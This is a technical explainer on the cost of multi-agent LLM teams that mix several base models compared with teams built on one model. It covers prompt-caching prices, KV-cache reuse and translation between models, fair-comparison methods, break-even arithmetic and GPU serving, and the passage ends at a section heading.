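# The cost of running several AI models together, compared with a team of agents on one model

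## What is being compared and how to count its cost

A large language model is a program that continues a text, one small piece at a time. Most products that use such models now call them many times for a single job. An *agent* is a model that software calls in a loop. The software gives the model a role, instructions and a set of tools, runs the tool commands it returns, and adds the results to the next call until the job ends. Developers can also put several agents on one job, either running them all on the same model or mixing models from different developers. Advocates of mixing expect it to make the group more robust, since models with different training should fail on different questions. Mixing also costs money and takes time and engineering work.

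A *base model* here means a trained language model with its own weights, such as one release of Claude, GPT or Qwen. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (Xu et al., 2026) defines an agent by its base model, the prompt that sets its role, and its tools. A team whose agents all use the same base model is a *single-model team* ("homogeneous" in the literature), however different their roles. A team that uses two or more base models is a *multi-model team* ("heterogeneous"). A team that uses both Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet is therefore multi-model, even though one company trained them.

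### The main arrangements

One example of a coding task is fixing a web shop's billing code that charges some customers twice when a payment times out. An engineer wants a patch that stops the double charges and passes the project's tests.

With *routing*, software picks one model based on the bug report, perhaps a cheap one for a typing error or an expensive one for the double charge. Only that model works on the patch.

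With *voting*, several models answer separately and the most common answer is chosen. This suits questions with short answers, such as which function contains the fault. Two correct patches rarely match character for character, so a vote on patches needs some way to group them, for instance by the tests they pass.

*Fusion* adds a model that writes a new patch from all the candidate patches. Mixture-of-Agents, which stacks such steps in layers, is the usual example.

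The fourth arrangement divides the work by role. A *planner* writes the steps: reproduce the double charge, find the retry logic, add a check, run the tests. An *executor* edits files and runs commands. A *verifier* inspects the result and accepts it or sends it back. Voting, fusion and role teams also work with a single base model, which makes it possible to compare one model with several.

### Tokens and caches

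Models process text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and providers charge per token. In the first stage of a call, called *prefill*, the model processes the whole input and computes intermediate results called keys and values for every token. In the second stage, it generates the output one token at a time, and each new token depends on everything before it. The *KV cache* stores the keys and values so the model doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. Only the model that produced them can use them, so when a team passes text from one model to another, the second model must compute its own.

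An agent's history grows with each tool result, and every call sends all of it again. *Prompt caching* makes this affordable. The provider keeps the KV cache for a while and discounts any input that begins with exactly the same tokens as text the same model recently processed. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* gives savings of up to 90% on input cost and up to 80% on the wait for the first output token, for prompts of at least 1,024 tokens. Storing the text can cost extra. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to keep it for five minutes and twice the price for an hour, and OpenAI charges 1.25 times from GPT-5.6 onward. Reading it back costs a tenth of the input price on most Anthropic models and a twentieth on Claude Opus 5.5, so the five-minute option saves money after a single reuse.

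### The cost of one task

A team's bill is the sum of what its roles cost. Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, write this as

C(task) = sum over roles r of C(r)

and compute each role's share by one of two rules. For a model behind a provider's API,

C(r) = fresh input tokens × input price + cached input tokens × cached price + output tokens × output price

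where the token counts cover every call the role makes during the task. For a model on the team's own or rented hardware,

C(r) = GPUs × price per GPU-hour × hours held ÷ tasks completed

Suppose the executor in the billing example starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions, bug report and source code and makes 20 calls. Each call adds 2,000 tokens to the history, 500 of which are the model's own output. Over the whole job, the model receives 780,000 input tokens, but only 58,000 of them are new. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. At those prices, the job costs $4.15 without caching and about $0.97 with it, including the surcharge for storing text in the cache. The formula omits that surcharge and gives $0.90.

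With self-hosting, the GPUs cost the same whether or not they have work to do, so the cost per task depends on how many tasks the team completes. Two H100 GPUs cost $11.22 for three hours at the hourly rate Jiang and colleagues used, $1.87 per GPU. That is 11 cents a task if the team completes a hundred tasks in that time, and $1.12 if it completes ten.

Both rules cover only the cost of model serving. Jiang and colleagues estimated that tool execution and orchestration add less than 5% to that cost and left them out. They also left out the time people spend building and testing the system, which is included as a fixed cost in the break-even calculation below.

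### What many agents cost over one

Going from one agent to a multi-model team takes two steps, and each has its own price:

C(multi-model team) − C(one agent) = [C(single-model team) − C(one agent)] + [C(multi-model team) − C(single-model team)]

The first bracket is the cost of messages, repeated context and extra turns, which a team incurs even when all its agents share a model. Only the second bracket is the extra cost of using several models, and it can be negative if one of the added models is cheap. Published figures often combine the two.

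The best-known example comes from Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), an engineering account of a product in which a lead agent splits a question among subagents that search in parallel. Anthropic reports that single agents use about 4 times as many tokens as chats, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. If the two averages cover comparable work, a team uses about 4 times as many tokens as a single agent (15 ÷ 4 = 3.75). Jiang and colleagues, among others, quote the 15 as though it compared a team with a single agent.

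Anthropic's other figure is a 90.2% gain over a single agent, Claude Opus 4, on the company's internal evaluation. The gain is relative, meaning the team scored about 1.9 times as high as the single agent, not 90 percentage points higher. The team used Opus 4 as its lead and Claude Sonnet 4 for its subagents, so the figure combines the effects of more agents, more tokens and a second model. Anthropic's analysis suggests that the tokens mattered most, since token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. The company also warned that most coding tasks contain less work that agents can do in parallel than research does, which is relevant to the billing example.

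Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, isolated the effect of team structure better. They tested 260 configurations on six benchmarks, comparing one single-agent design with four team designs and using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They kept prompts and tools the same throughout and gave single agents proportionally more reasoning rounds so that the budgets matched. The average effect of using a team was −0.3%, but the effect varied widely. On financial analysis, a team under a central coordinator raised the success rate from 0.349 to 0.631, a relative gain of 80.8%. On a planning game set in Minecraft, a team of agents working independently lowered the success rate from 0.568 to 0.170, a relative loss of 70%.

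The traces help explain the difference. An analyst's question splits naturally into regulatory news, company filings and operations, which three agents can research at the same time. In the game, a single agent crafted a wall in three moves: looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting. The team gave the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although both were already visible, and used its budget on messages.

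Software repair fell between these extremes, with teams doing slightly worse than single agents. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from GitHub, single agents solved 52.2% of tasks and the four team designs solved between 44.4% and 51.1%. Each configuration was tested on only 20 tasks, with confidence intervals of roughly 20 points either way, so no single comparison proves much. The results do fit the pattern that Kim and colleagues consider their most robust, which is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks.

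The same study reports a coordination overhead of 58% to 515%. These percentages match the increase in turns, from 7.2 for one agent to between 11.4 and 44.3 for teams, but readers may mistake them for an increase in cost. Kim and colleagues held the total number of reasoning tokens equal. They also report 1.6 to 5 times fewer successes per token for teams, which is hard to reconcile with equal budgets unless the token count includes text that agents processed repeatedly.

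*Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues, 2026) reports a small industrial comparison of a single agent and a team of agents. Both systems diagnosed failed overnight tests at Westermo, a Swedish maker of network equipment. They used GPT-5.4 and the same data, so the difference in cost comes entirely from using a team instead of a single agent. Over 120 runs, the single agent took about 40 seconds and cost about 0.75 kronor per report, while the team took about 130 seconds and cost 1.5 to 1.75 kronor. Six engineers saw no consistent difference in quality across the two failures they judged. The single agent used more tokens, but most of them were cached input, and the team's fresh input and output cost more. Comparing token counts alone would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about which system was cheaper.

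Xu and colleagues explain why this can happen. If every role runs on the same base model, one agent can play the roles in turn in one conversation. At each step it runs prefill only on the new text, while separate agents each process the shared history afresh. They prove that the two set-ups give the same distribution of transcripts under fairly strict conditions, such as tools that always return the same result for the same input and roles that see the same history. On their benchmarks the single agent matched the single-model teams at lower cost. So the cheapest serious alternative to a multi-model team may be one agent that changes roles.

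### A fair comparison

A team makes many calls, and a model that gets many attempts does better even without teamwork. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a proposed standard for such comparisons, re-examined nine published studies with this in mind. In one of them, Choi and colleagues had five copies of a model debate their answers. A single run averaged 0.670 and the debate scored 0.715, apparently a gain of 4.5 points. But a majority vote over the agents' first answers, before any debate, scored 0.747. The debate therefore lowered the score by 3.2 points and added the cost of the extra calls.

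Across the nine studies, teams beat a single run in 123 of the comparisons that also had a repeated-sampling baseline, but in 53 of those 123 they did not beat that baseline. On average, teams were 4.2 points behind baselines with repeated samples or a matched resource. Six of the nine studies began as sceptical audits, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi says the average describes this collection, not the wider literature.

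The first requirement is to compare a multi-model team with the *best* single model available. If a mix of models A and B beats A, the most likely reason is that B is better than A. The gap between models can outweigh the effect of any arrangement. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 alone, with a vote over five samples, reliably beat the most elaborate teams built on the older GPT-4o while using less than half as many tokens.

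The budgets must match as well. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and teams equal budgets of thinking tokens, and the single agents matched or beat the teams on questions that need several linked facts. Dollars are a better unit when comparing several models, because a token from one costs many times a token from another. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also asks researchers to log total tokens, thinking tokens, waiting time, independent samples and tool calls, and to declare before the experiment which of these will match. Budgets often can't be matched exactly, so what one can conclude depends on which side spent more. To show that a team is better, it must beat a baseline that spent at least as much. A baseline that did equally well and spent no more is enough to refute the claim.

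To match costs for a pair of models, Jiang and colleagues plot the two single-model teams by cost and accuracy, draw a line between them, and check whether the mixed team lies above the line at its own cost. Each point on the line represents a way of splitting the tasks between the two single-model teams. The method has two weaknesses. A third model may beat both models in the pair. And if the mixed team costs more than either single-model team, it falls beyond the end of the line, so the baseline is the more expensive single-model team, and the comparison doesn't adjust for the difference in cost.

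Five agents should be compared with at least five samples from one model, but this requirement for equal calls does not replace the budget rule. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment, five agents debating over three rounds made 15 calls but used as many tokens as about 22 independent samples, because every agent had to process the others' messages.

Finally, whoever picks the team must pick it on different tasks from those that produce the final score. Xu and colleagues, for example, set aside a fifth of each benchmark for choosing a design. The temptation is greater with several models because there is more to choose from. Four models in two roles give 16 teams, of which 12 are mixed and 4 are not. Suppose all 16 are equally good, succeed half the time, and take a test of 100 tasks with independent results. The luckiest of the 12 mixed teams will then beat the luckiest of the 4 others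 by about three points on average. (On shared tasks the results are correlated and the illusion shrinks, but it does not disappear.)

Teams can still be useful. Jwalapuram and colleagues found that automatically designed teams cost up to ten times as much as taking five samples and a vote, and usually did no better. But a team they designed by hand, for a financial task with clearly separable parts, did well on both accuracy and cost with all but the weakest of the models they tried.

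### When the extra cost pays

Suppose that a multi-model team passes a fair test. It still has to earn back the work of building it. Let F be the fixed cost of engineering and testing, g the gain in success rate, V the value of one success, and d the extra running cost per task. Each task then returns g × V − d more than the alternative would, and the team breaks even after

N = F / (g × V − d)

tasks. In the billing example, say that the mixed team costs $30,000 to build and test, a working patch is worth $20, and the team fixes 3 more bugs in every hundred at an extra 10 cents per bug. The return is 60 cents minus 10, and break-even comes at 60,000 bugs. If the true gain is 1 in a hundred, the figure rises to 300,000.

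If g × V is below d, the team loses money on every task and cannot break even at any volume. If the team is cheaper to run, d is negative, so it can break even with no gain in success. In that case, N is F divided by the saving per task.

The input g has to be a difference between success rates, so entering a relative gain is an easy mistake. Anthropic's 90.2% would be 18 points on a base of 20% and 36 points on a base of 40%. It is also easy to measure g and d against a single agent when the real alternative is a single-model team. This wrongly attributes to the second model any gain from the extra agents, along with the cost of their tokens.

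F also recurs, because when a provider replaces a model, someone has to test the team again and often rewrite its prompts. Kim and colleagues lost a model in the middle of their study when Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2026, so they ran two of their six benchmarks with eight models instead of nine. A company that handles 5,000 bugs a month would need a year to reach 60,000. If a provider retires one of the team's models after eight months, the company has to pay again before it has recovered the first payment. A team with three models has three retirement dates that could cause this.

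## Why each model must read the shared context again

In the billing example, the planner, the executor and the verifier all need the bug report, the source code and the notes made so far. If all three roles run on one model, they can share one stored KV cache of this text. If they run on three different models, each model must process the text separately, because the contents of a KV cache are specific to the model that produced it.

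### What a KV cache contains

Prefill starts from tokens, and different model families split the same text into different tokens. *Prefill-Free Cross-Family KV Cache Transfer for Heterogeneous Multi-Agent LLMs* (Yun, Lim and colleagues, 2026) uses the sentence "The unbelievable result." as an example. Qwen3 splits it into four tokens and Ministral-3 into six, because Ministral-3 breaks "unbelievable" into "unbel", "iev" and "able". A cache has one entry per token, so the third entry is for "result" in Qwen3's cache and for "iev" in Ministral-3's.

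The model then turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the list by two matrices of trained weights to get a key and a value, which it stores in the cache. To write a new token, the layer uses a third matrix to compute a query, compares the query with all the stored keys, and blends the values according to how well their keys match. Training adjusts the three matrices together, so matches between one model's queries and another model's keys have no useful meaning.

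Often the second model could not even load the first model's cache. The cache holds a separate set of keys and values for each layer, so a cache with 32 sets does not fit a model with 36 layers. Within each layer, the keys and values are divided among attention heads, and models differ in the number and width of their heads. *A Universal Context-Reuse Layer for Cross-Model KV Sharing* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists these differences in layer count and attention layout as obstacles, along with differences in tokenizer and internal representations.

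One model's cache can fail in another even when the two differ only in their weights. In *PrefillShare*, Woo, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave a fine-tuned model a growing share of its base model's cache. The two models had the same tokenizer and layers, but the fine-tuned model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell as the share grew and finally collapsed.

### How a single-model team loses its cache

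A team of agents on one model can also pay full price for every reading of the shared context if the agents' prompts begin differently. Prompt caching helps only up to the first token that differs. Above the first layer, each token's keys and values depend on the tokens before it, so changing the opening words changes the keys and values for everything after them, even where the later text is identical.

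Many teams start each prompt with the agent's role, such as "You are the planner" or "You are the verifier", and put the shared context after it. Those prompts differ within the first few tokens, so a prefix cache never matches the 50,000 tokens that follow. *When KV Cache Reuse Fails in Multi-Agent Systems* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives such role instructions as one reason why ordinary prefix caching often does little for teams. Woo and colleagues built a test workload on a common pattern, in which a main agent delegates to three specialists. The agents' prompts were 8,145 tokens long and shared only their first 16 tokens.

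Agents on one model can reuse the cache if the shared context comes first and the role instructions come last. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* uses a single agent that plays all the roles in turn. Each new role's instructions go at the end of the conversation as a user message, so everything before them stays the same and remains cached. A tool list that differs between roles breaks the match if it comes before the shared text. A summary that replaces old turns also breaks the match from the point where the summary begins. Agents that start at the same moment may also miss the cache, because it isn't finished when their calls arrive.

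If a single-model team has three roles and puts the role instructions before the shared context, it pays full price to read that context three times, as three separate models would. Adding two more models then doesn't increase the reading cost, but only because the single-model team wasn't reusing its cached context.

### What the repeated reading costs

Suppose a team uses a 50,000-token context in 12 calls. Input costs $2 per million tokens and cached input costs a tenth of that, so a full-price read costs $0.10 and a cached read costs $0.01. A single model reads the context once at full price and 11 times from its cache, for $0.21. Three models with four calls each make three full-price reads and nine cached ones, for $0.39. Without caching, either setup would cost $1.20.

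For k models, n calls and a cached price that is a fraction c of the normal one, the multi-model team pays

(k + c(n − k)) / (1 + c(n − 1))

times as much for reading as the single-model team. Here that is 3.9 ÷ 2.1, or about 1.86. The formula assumes that all the models charge the same price, count the same number of tokens and read the whole context.

Each extra model turns one cached read into a full-price read, which adds 9 cents however many calls follow. The cost ratio therefore shrinks as the number of calls grows. With three calls in total, three models making one call each cost 2.5 times as much as one model making all three ($0.30 against $0.12). With 100 calls in total, three models cost 1.17 times as much. On a team's own hardware, a cached read needs no new prefill, so c is close to zero and three models do nearly three times the prefill work of one.

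The storage fees and discounts described earlier change these figures, as do expiry and a growing history. The table gives the reading cost of the same 12 calls under different assumptions.

| Assumptions | One model | Three models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No caching | $1.20 | $1.20 | 1.0 |
| Cached reads at a tenth, no storage fee | $0.21 | $0.39 | 1.9 |
| Cached reads at a tenth, storage at 1.25 times the input price | $0.235 | $0.465 | 2.0 |
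| Cached reads at a tenth, one-hour storage at twice the input price | $0.31 | $0.69 | 2.2 |
| Cached reads at a twentieth, storage at 1.25 times | $0.18 | $0.42 | 2.3 |
| Cached reads at a tenth, no storage fee, history grows by 2,000 tokens a call | $0.28 | $0.52 | 1.9 |
| Storage at 1.25 times for five minutes, and three models return too late | $0.235 | $1.50 | 6.4 |

Each model's first read of the shared context incurs a fee for storing it in the cache, so a team with three models pays the fee three times. Where caching is optional, paying the normal price is cheaper for a model that will read the context only once. A larger discount on cached reads lowers the cost of both kinds of team, but it lowers the single-model team's cost by a greater proportion because a larger share of that team's reads come from the cache. The larger discount on Claude Opus 5.5 therefore makes mixing models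 more expensive relative to using one model.

When the history grows, every token in it by a model's last call is charged at full price for that model. With three models taking turns, the history is 68,000, 70,000 and 72,000 tokens long at their last calls, compared with 72,000 for one model alone. The extra cost rises from 18 cents to 25 cents and keeps rising as the history grows. It would be a little lower if each model made its four calls in a row, because the first two models would finish while the history was shorter.

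Cache expiry adds the most to the cost. Suppose a call starts every two minutes and stored text expires five minutes after its last use. With one model, the cache never expires between calls. With three models in rotation, each model is called only every six minutes, so its cache has always expired and every call incurs the storage charge again. The total for the three models is $1.50, which is more than it would be without caching. Storing the text for one hour lowers the total to $0.69, and running each model's calls in a row lowers it to $0.465.

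These ratios include only input costs. If each call produces 1,000 output tokens at $10 per million, output adds 12 cents to each total in the basic example, and the ratio drops from 1.86 to 1.55. Reading the context again also adds little cost when the extra model is much cheaper than the first.

### Replacing the team with one agent

A single agent that changes roles doesn't have to reread the shared context, and Xu and colleagues measured how much this saves. They took team designs from AFlow, an existing program that searches for them, and ran the designs both with separate agents and with a single agent, using GPT-4o mini in each case. They also wrote a search program, OneFlow, which favours designs with fewer agents and longer instructions.

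The largest saving was on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several documents. Running AFlow's design as one agent cut the cost of the benchmark from $1.438 to $0.530. The score also fell, from 72.1 to 68.4 out of 100, measured by word overlap with the correct answer. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the cost stayed at $0.198. The single agent scored lower than AFlow's team on four of six benchmarks, mostly by two points or less.

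One possible cause of those losses is that the single agent has the earlier answers in its context, even when it plays a role that was supposed to answer independently. The proof by Xu and colleagues requires a shared history, so it may not cover a design made for separate agents.

OneFlow's designs did better, costing $0.278 on HotpotQA and scoring 73.5 whether one agent or several ran them. So most of the possible saving on that benchmark came from a more compact design, not the cache. On the other five benchmarks, running OneFlow's design as one agent cut its cost by 10% to 38% without lowering its score.

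Xu and colleagues calculated the savings for GPT-4o mini rather than measuring them from a bill. They counted each token in the final conversation once, which treats cached reads as free. A provider that charges a tenth of the normal input price for cached reads would bill more. OpenAI also doesn't discount short prompts. In a separate run of HumanEval on Qwen-3 8B, OneFlow's team of agents used an average of 920 input tokens per problem across all its calls, which is too few to qualify.

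The Qwen run measured speed on a server with the cache switched on. AFlow's design took 53.5 seconds per problem as one agent and 55.0 as a team. OneFlow's took 4.8 seconds as one agent and 4.3 as a team, and the server completed about 30% fewer problems per second. Accuracy rose slightly for OneFlow and by 3.7 points for AFlow. A cache saves prefill time, and prompts this short need little prefill, so the result doesn't show what would happen with a 50,000-token context.

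The study also included a small test in which AFlow searched for a design that could use both GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. On DROP, which asks for counting and arithmetic over a passage, the mixed team scored 85.5. That beat every design using GPT-4o mini alone, but OneFlow's design on Haiku alone scored 87.5. One would expect this if the stronger model did the useful work and the weaker one held it back. On HumanEval the mixed team scored 87.0, below every one-model design, and it also trailed on a second coding benchmark. On two maths benchmarks and HotpotQA, it matched the best one-model design or beat it by less than half a point.

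This is weak evidence against mixing models. It comes from one automatic search of 20 rounds, and Xu and colleagues say the resulting teams were not well optimised. Both models are also small and old. The test does show that giving a search program a second model is not enough to produce a better team.

### Sharing a cache between versions of one model

Several research groups have tried to let different models use one cache. The more the models have in common, the easier this is.

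The closest relatives are models that differ only by an adapter. An adapter is a pair of small matrices added to a model's frozen weights, and training changes only the small matrices. A team can give each role its own adapter and run them all on one large model, the backbone. Jeon, Ha and Kim (2026), in *LRAgent*, noticed that the value cache of such a role splits into two parts:

value cache = X·W + (X·A)·B

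X stands for the numbers entering the layer, W for the backbone's weights, and A and B for the adapter's two matrices. The first part, X·W, is nearly the same for every role. The second part, X·A·B, is small and specific to the role, and losing it reduces accuracy. X·A takes very little memory because it has only eight numbers per token in this set-up.

The milder version of LRAgent stores the first part once for the whole team and keeps X·A separately for each role. With three roles, this cuts cache memory to about a third. Each role must still do most of the prefill computation for text it has not seen, so throughput rose by at most 1.42 times. The stronger version trains all the roles to share the matrix A, so the team can store X·A once as well. A new role can then skip prefill for text already in the cache. Throughput rose by up to 2.46 times, and the total wait for first tokens fell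 by up to 4.44 times.

Jeon and colleagues tested planning, acting and reviewing roles on two 8-billion-parameter models. Average accuracy fell by at most 0.7 points with the milder version and 1.5 with the stronger one. Sharing the whole cache without separating the parts lowered accuracy by up to 5.3 points. The speed gains depend on length. With one of the models, the stronger version raised throughput by 7% at 1,900 tokens and multiplied it by 2.46 at 33,700.

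PrefillShare allows the roles to differ more. The base model does all the prefill, and each role has a fully fine-tuned copy that only writes the output. During fine-tuning, each copy learns to work from the base model's cache, which prevents the collapse Woo and colleagues saw when they passed a cache between models without this training. The copies came within 1% of ordinary fine-tuning on maths, coding and tool use.

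The PrefillShare paper compares its system with one that ran separate prefill for each of four models on the same eight GPUs. At low load, the two performed alike. At high load, PrefillShare completed up to twice as much work, and the waiting time that 95% of requests stay below was up to 4.5 times shorter. Some of this gain comes from pooling GPUs, not from sharing text. Even when only 16 tokens matched, throughput rose by 79% at one of the higher loads, because any free prefill GPU could serve any role.

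Both methods need open weights and extra training for every role, and the models for all roles must be trained from the same base model. That suits a team of specialists, but such a team probably gets little of the variety that combining models from different developers is supposed to bring.

### Translating a cache between model families

A model can use the cache of a model from a different family only after the cache is converted. According to Li and colleagues, this is worthwhile only if conversion and its overhead cost less than prefill and the answers remain good enough.

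HeteroFold, the method of Yun and colleagues, leaves both models unchanged and works in three steps:

1. It aligns the tokens by the character at which each one ends. When Qwen3 sends "The unbelievable result." to Ministral-3, the pieces "unbel" and "iev" end in the middle of a Qwen token, so they borrow the entry for "The". The piece "able" gets the entry for the whole word.
2. It matches layers by relative depth and combines three of the sender's layers to predict each of the receiver's.
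3. It converts the keys and values with a fixed linear formula. To find the formula, the researchers ran both models on 1,600 sample prompts and adjusted the result until the receiver's attention came close to what its own prefill would have produced.

The first step is essential. With Ministral-3 as sender and Llama 3.1 as receiver, HeteroFold scored 50.3 on HotpotQA, but only 0.7 when the researchers paired tokens by position instead.

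At 32,000 tokens, transferring a cache from Llama-3.1-8B to Ministral-3-14B took 0.48 seconds, while Ministral took 5.17 seconds to prefill the text itself. The transfer was 10.7 times faster, but that figure excludes the time Llama needed to build the cache, so it measures the time saved only when Llama had to read the text anyway.

Ministral scored 64.6 on HotpotQA when it read the text itself, but only 39.0 with Llama's translated cache. Llama scored 57.5 when it read the text itself, so letting Llama answer would have been better. Translating Ministral's cache for Qwen3-4B lowered the score only slightly, from 56.1 to 52.7.

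HeteroFold also matched ordinary text in a test of group discussion. Agents on the three models worked in groups of three or four, where each agent held a private fact and the group had to combine them. After 15 rounds, the groups averaged 30.6% correct with translated caches and 29.2% with text. But the messages were at most 160 tokens long, so translated caches could save little reading.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *KV Cache Translation Across Heterogeneous Large Language Models*, use several translators for each pair of models and a small router that chooses among them for every token. They insert the translated cache entries into only some of the receiver's layers. Inserting them early lets their errors pass through many layers, but inserting them late leaves few layers to correct those errors. In a trial that translated a GPT-2 cache for another copy of GPT-2, errors were lowest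 when the entries went into the middle layers.

The tests used models with 3 to 4 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Receivers using caches translated from another model kept an average of 95.0% of their normal accuracy on multiple-choice and yes/no questions. Some losses were much larger. On medical research questions, Llama's accuracy fell from 71.7% to 44.3% with a cache from Gemma. On questions whose answers appear word for word in a passage, the receivers scored 120.6% of their normal result. A receiver using a faithful copy of its own cache would score about 100%, so the translation evidently changes the receiver's behaviour, in this case for the better.

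Lee and colleagues emphasize memory savings. They keep the cache of one "hub" agent, delete the other agents' caches, and translate the hub's cache when another agent needs the history. In a test where all the agents ran on the same model, cache memory per generated token stayed nearly constant as the group grew from 2 to 16 agents. In a separate test with ten agents, alternating between Llama and Qwen, the method also used much less memory than keeping every cache.

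Li and colleagues tried a larger gap in size, passing a cache from Llama 3.1-70B to Qwen2.5-7B. The Qwen model scored 44.0% with that cache and 45.7% after its own prefill. The handoff took 138 milliseconds instead of 899, again without counting the sender's prefill. Building a cache on a 70-billion-parameter model just to save a 7-billion-parameter model its prefill would make no sense. Within the Qwen family, a cache from the 7-billion-parameter model raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 27.6% to 34.5%. The gain is eight questions out of 116, so it needs a larger test.

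Translation between models also requires upkeep. HeteroFold needs a separate formula for each direction between every pair of models, which comes to six formulas for three models and 20 for five. Replacing one of the five models means refitting eight formulas.

All these methods read or write the cache directly, so a team needs the weights of every model. A team that mixes Claude and GPT through their APIs can't use these methods. It can still reduce its costs by putting the shared text first, having each model make its calls in a row, and sending the second model less text. In the billing example, a verifier that needs only the patch, the failing test and the retry code might read 5,000 tokens for 1 cent, compared with 10 cents for the full context.

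### Judges are sensitive to reused caches

Most of these studies measure accuracy, which can stay the same even when behaviour changes. Liang and colleagues studied a judge, an agent that reads several candidate answers, chooses the best one and gives a final answer. Four agents each wrote a candidate, and the judge processed the same four texts either with a full prefill or by reusing cache entries from when the agents wrote them. The agents and the judge all ran on Llama-3.2-3B, so the cache entries didn't need to be translated between models.

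One of the methods they tested, KVCOMM, corrects the reused entries for their new context and falls back on normal prefill when the correction looks unreliable. On GSM8K, with candidates that built on one another, the judge chose the same candidate as after a full prefill 87.9% of the time, but KVCOMM had reused only about 30% of the candidate texts. When the researchers shuffled the candidates for both versions of the judge, agreement fell to 51.8%. With KVCOMM, final answers were 64.1% accurate in the original order and 63.8% in the shuffled order, both about 7 points below full prefill.

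The problem is clearer on HumanEval. With shuffled candidates, reuse raised the judge's accuracy from 31.7% to 49.7%, but the judge made the same choice as it did with full prefill in only 21.7% of cases. Choosing at random among four candidates would match 25% of the time. Measuring accuracy alone would miss this change, which matters when a later step depends on the choice itself, such as when software applies the patch the judge selected.

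In a full prefill, the cache entries for the second candidate contain information about the first, which lets the judge compare the two candidates. When an agent writes its candidate without seeing the others, its cache entries contain no information about them. Liang and colleagues found that reusing such entries weakened attention between candidates, especially for those later in the prompt.

A translated cache would add conversion errors to this. The verifier is also the role where a different model seems most attractive, so it is safer to let it run prefill on all the candidates together. If the candidates total 5,000 tokens, that costs 1 cent at the prices above.

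## Serving several models on your own GPUs

When a team calls models through an API, the provider keeps each model loaded on its own hardware, shares it among many customers and recovers the expense through the price per token. An operator who hosts the models has to decide which ones to keep loaded. Each added model takes up memory, splits the traffic and needs its own spare capacity for busy periods.

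### Memory for weights and caches

A GPU runs a model at full speed only when the weights are in the GPU's own memory. At 16 bits, each weight takes two bytes, so a model with 32 billion weights fills 64 GB. Three agents sharing one such model need 64 GB for weights, while three agents on three different models of that size need 192 GB.

KV caches have to fit in the remaining memory. Suppose each model has 64 layers, each with 8 attention heads for keys and values, 128 numbers per head and two bytes per number. One token's keys and values take 2 × 64 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 262,144 bytes, so a 50,000-token context takes 13.1 GB. A single-model team can store that context once for all three agents, provided their prompts begin with it. Three different models each need their own cache, for a total of 39.3 GB per job.

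The table shows how many such jobs fit on 80 GB GPUs if the serving software takes 8 GB per GPU and the weights are spread over all the GPUs. It counts only the shared context.

| GPUs | One model: left for caches | One model: jobs that fit | Three models: left for caches | Three models: jobs that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 GB | 0 | weights do not fit | 0 |
| 2 | 80 GB | 6 | weights do not fit | 0 |
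| 4 | 224 GB | 17 | 96 GB | 2 |
| 8 | 512 GB | 39 | 384 GB | 9 |

With more GPUs, the gap narrows towards a factor of three. The weights matter less, but each model still needs its own cache of the context. The operator can narrow the gap further by moving a waiting model's cache to the server's main memory.

The memory comparison changes when an operator has too much traffic for one copy of the model. Three copies of one model take 192 GB, the same as three different models. But any copy can serve any agent, whereas with different models, a request for the verifier has to wait for the verifier's model.

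### Smaller batches and separate queues

*LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026), a survey of model serving, explains that a GPU must read all of a model's weights from memory to write one token. Serving software handles requests in batches so that one reading of the weights produces a token for every request in the batch. If 12 requests share one model with 64 GB of weights, one reading yields 12 tokens. If the same requests are split evenly among three models of that size, the GPUs must read 192 GB of weights to produce those 12 tokens. Total reading less than triples, because the GPUs also read each request's KV cache, which batching doesn't reduce. In very large batches, calculation takes longer than reading, so the extra reading matters less.

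Splitting the traffic also makes requests wait longer, even when the total load stays the same. Suppose three GPUs each handle one request at a time, taking 10 seconds on average. Requests arrive at random, averaging 14.4 a minute in total, which keeps the GPUs busy 80% of the time. If all three GPUs run the same model, they can share one queue, and standard queueing formulas give an average wait of about 11 seconds. If each GPU runs a different model and receives a third of the requests, the average wait is 40 seconds, because a request for the planner may have to wait even when the verifier's GPU is idle.

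With three separate queues, the operator would have to run the GPUs at 52% load instead of 80% to bring the wait back down to 11 seconds. The same hardware would then serve 35% less traffic, because each model needs its own spare capacity.

An even split is the best case. If half the requests go to the planner, its GPU receives 7.2 a minute and can finish only 6, so its queue grows without limit while the other two GPUs are idle 40% of the time. Real servers handle many requests at once, so these waiting times are illustrative, but new requests queue in the same way once the memory for caches is full.

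GPUs are often underused even without agent teams. *Towards Efficient and Practical GPU Multitasking in the Era of LLM* (Xing, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) cites utilisation as low as 10% for inference, which it attributes partly to operators buying enough GPUs for peak demand. A multi-model team can lower utilisation further. If a team uses three models and its agents work in turn on one task at a time, two of the models are idle at any moment.

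### Swapping models in and out

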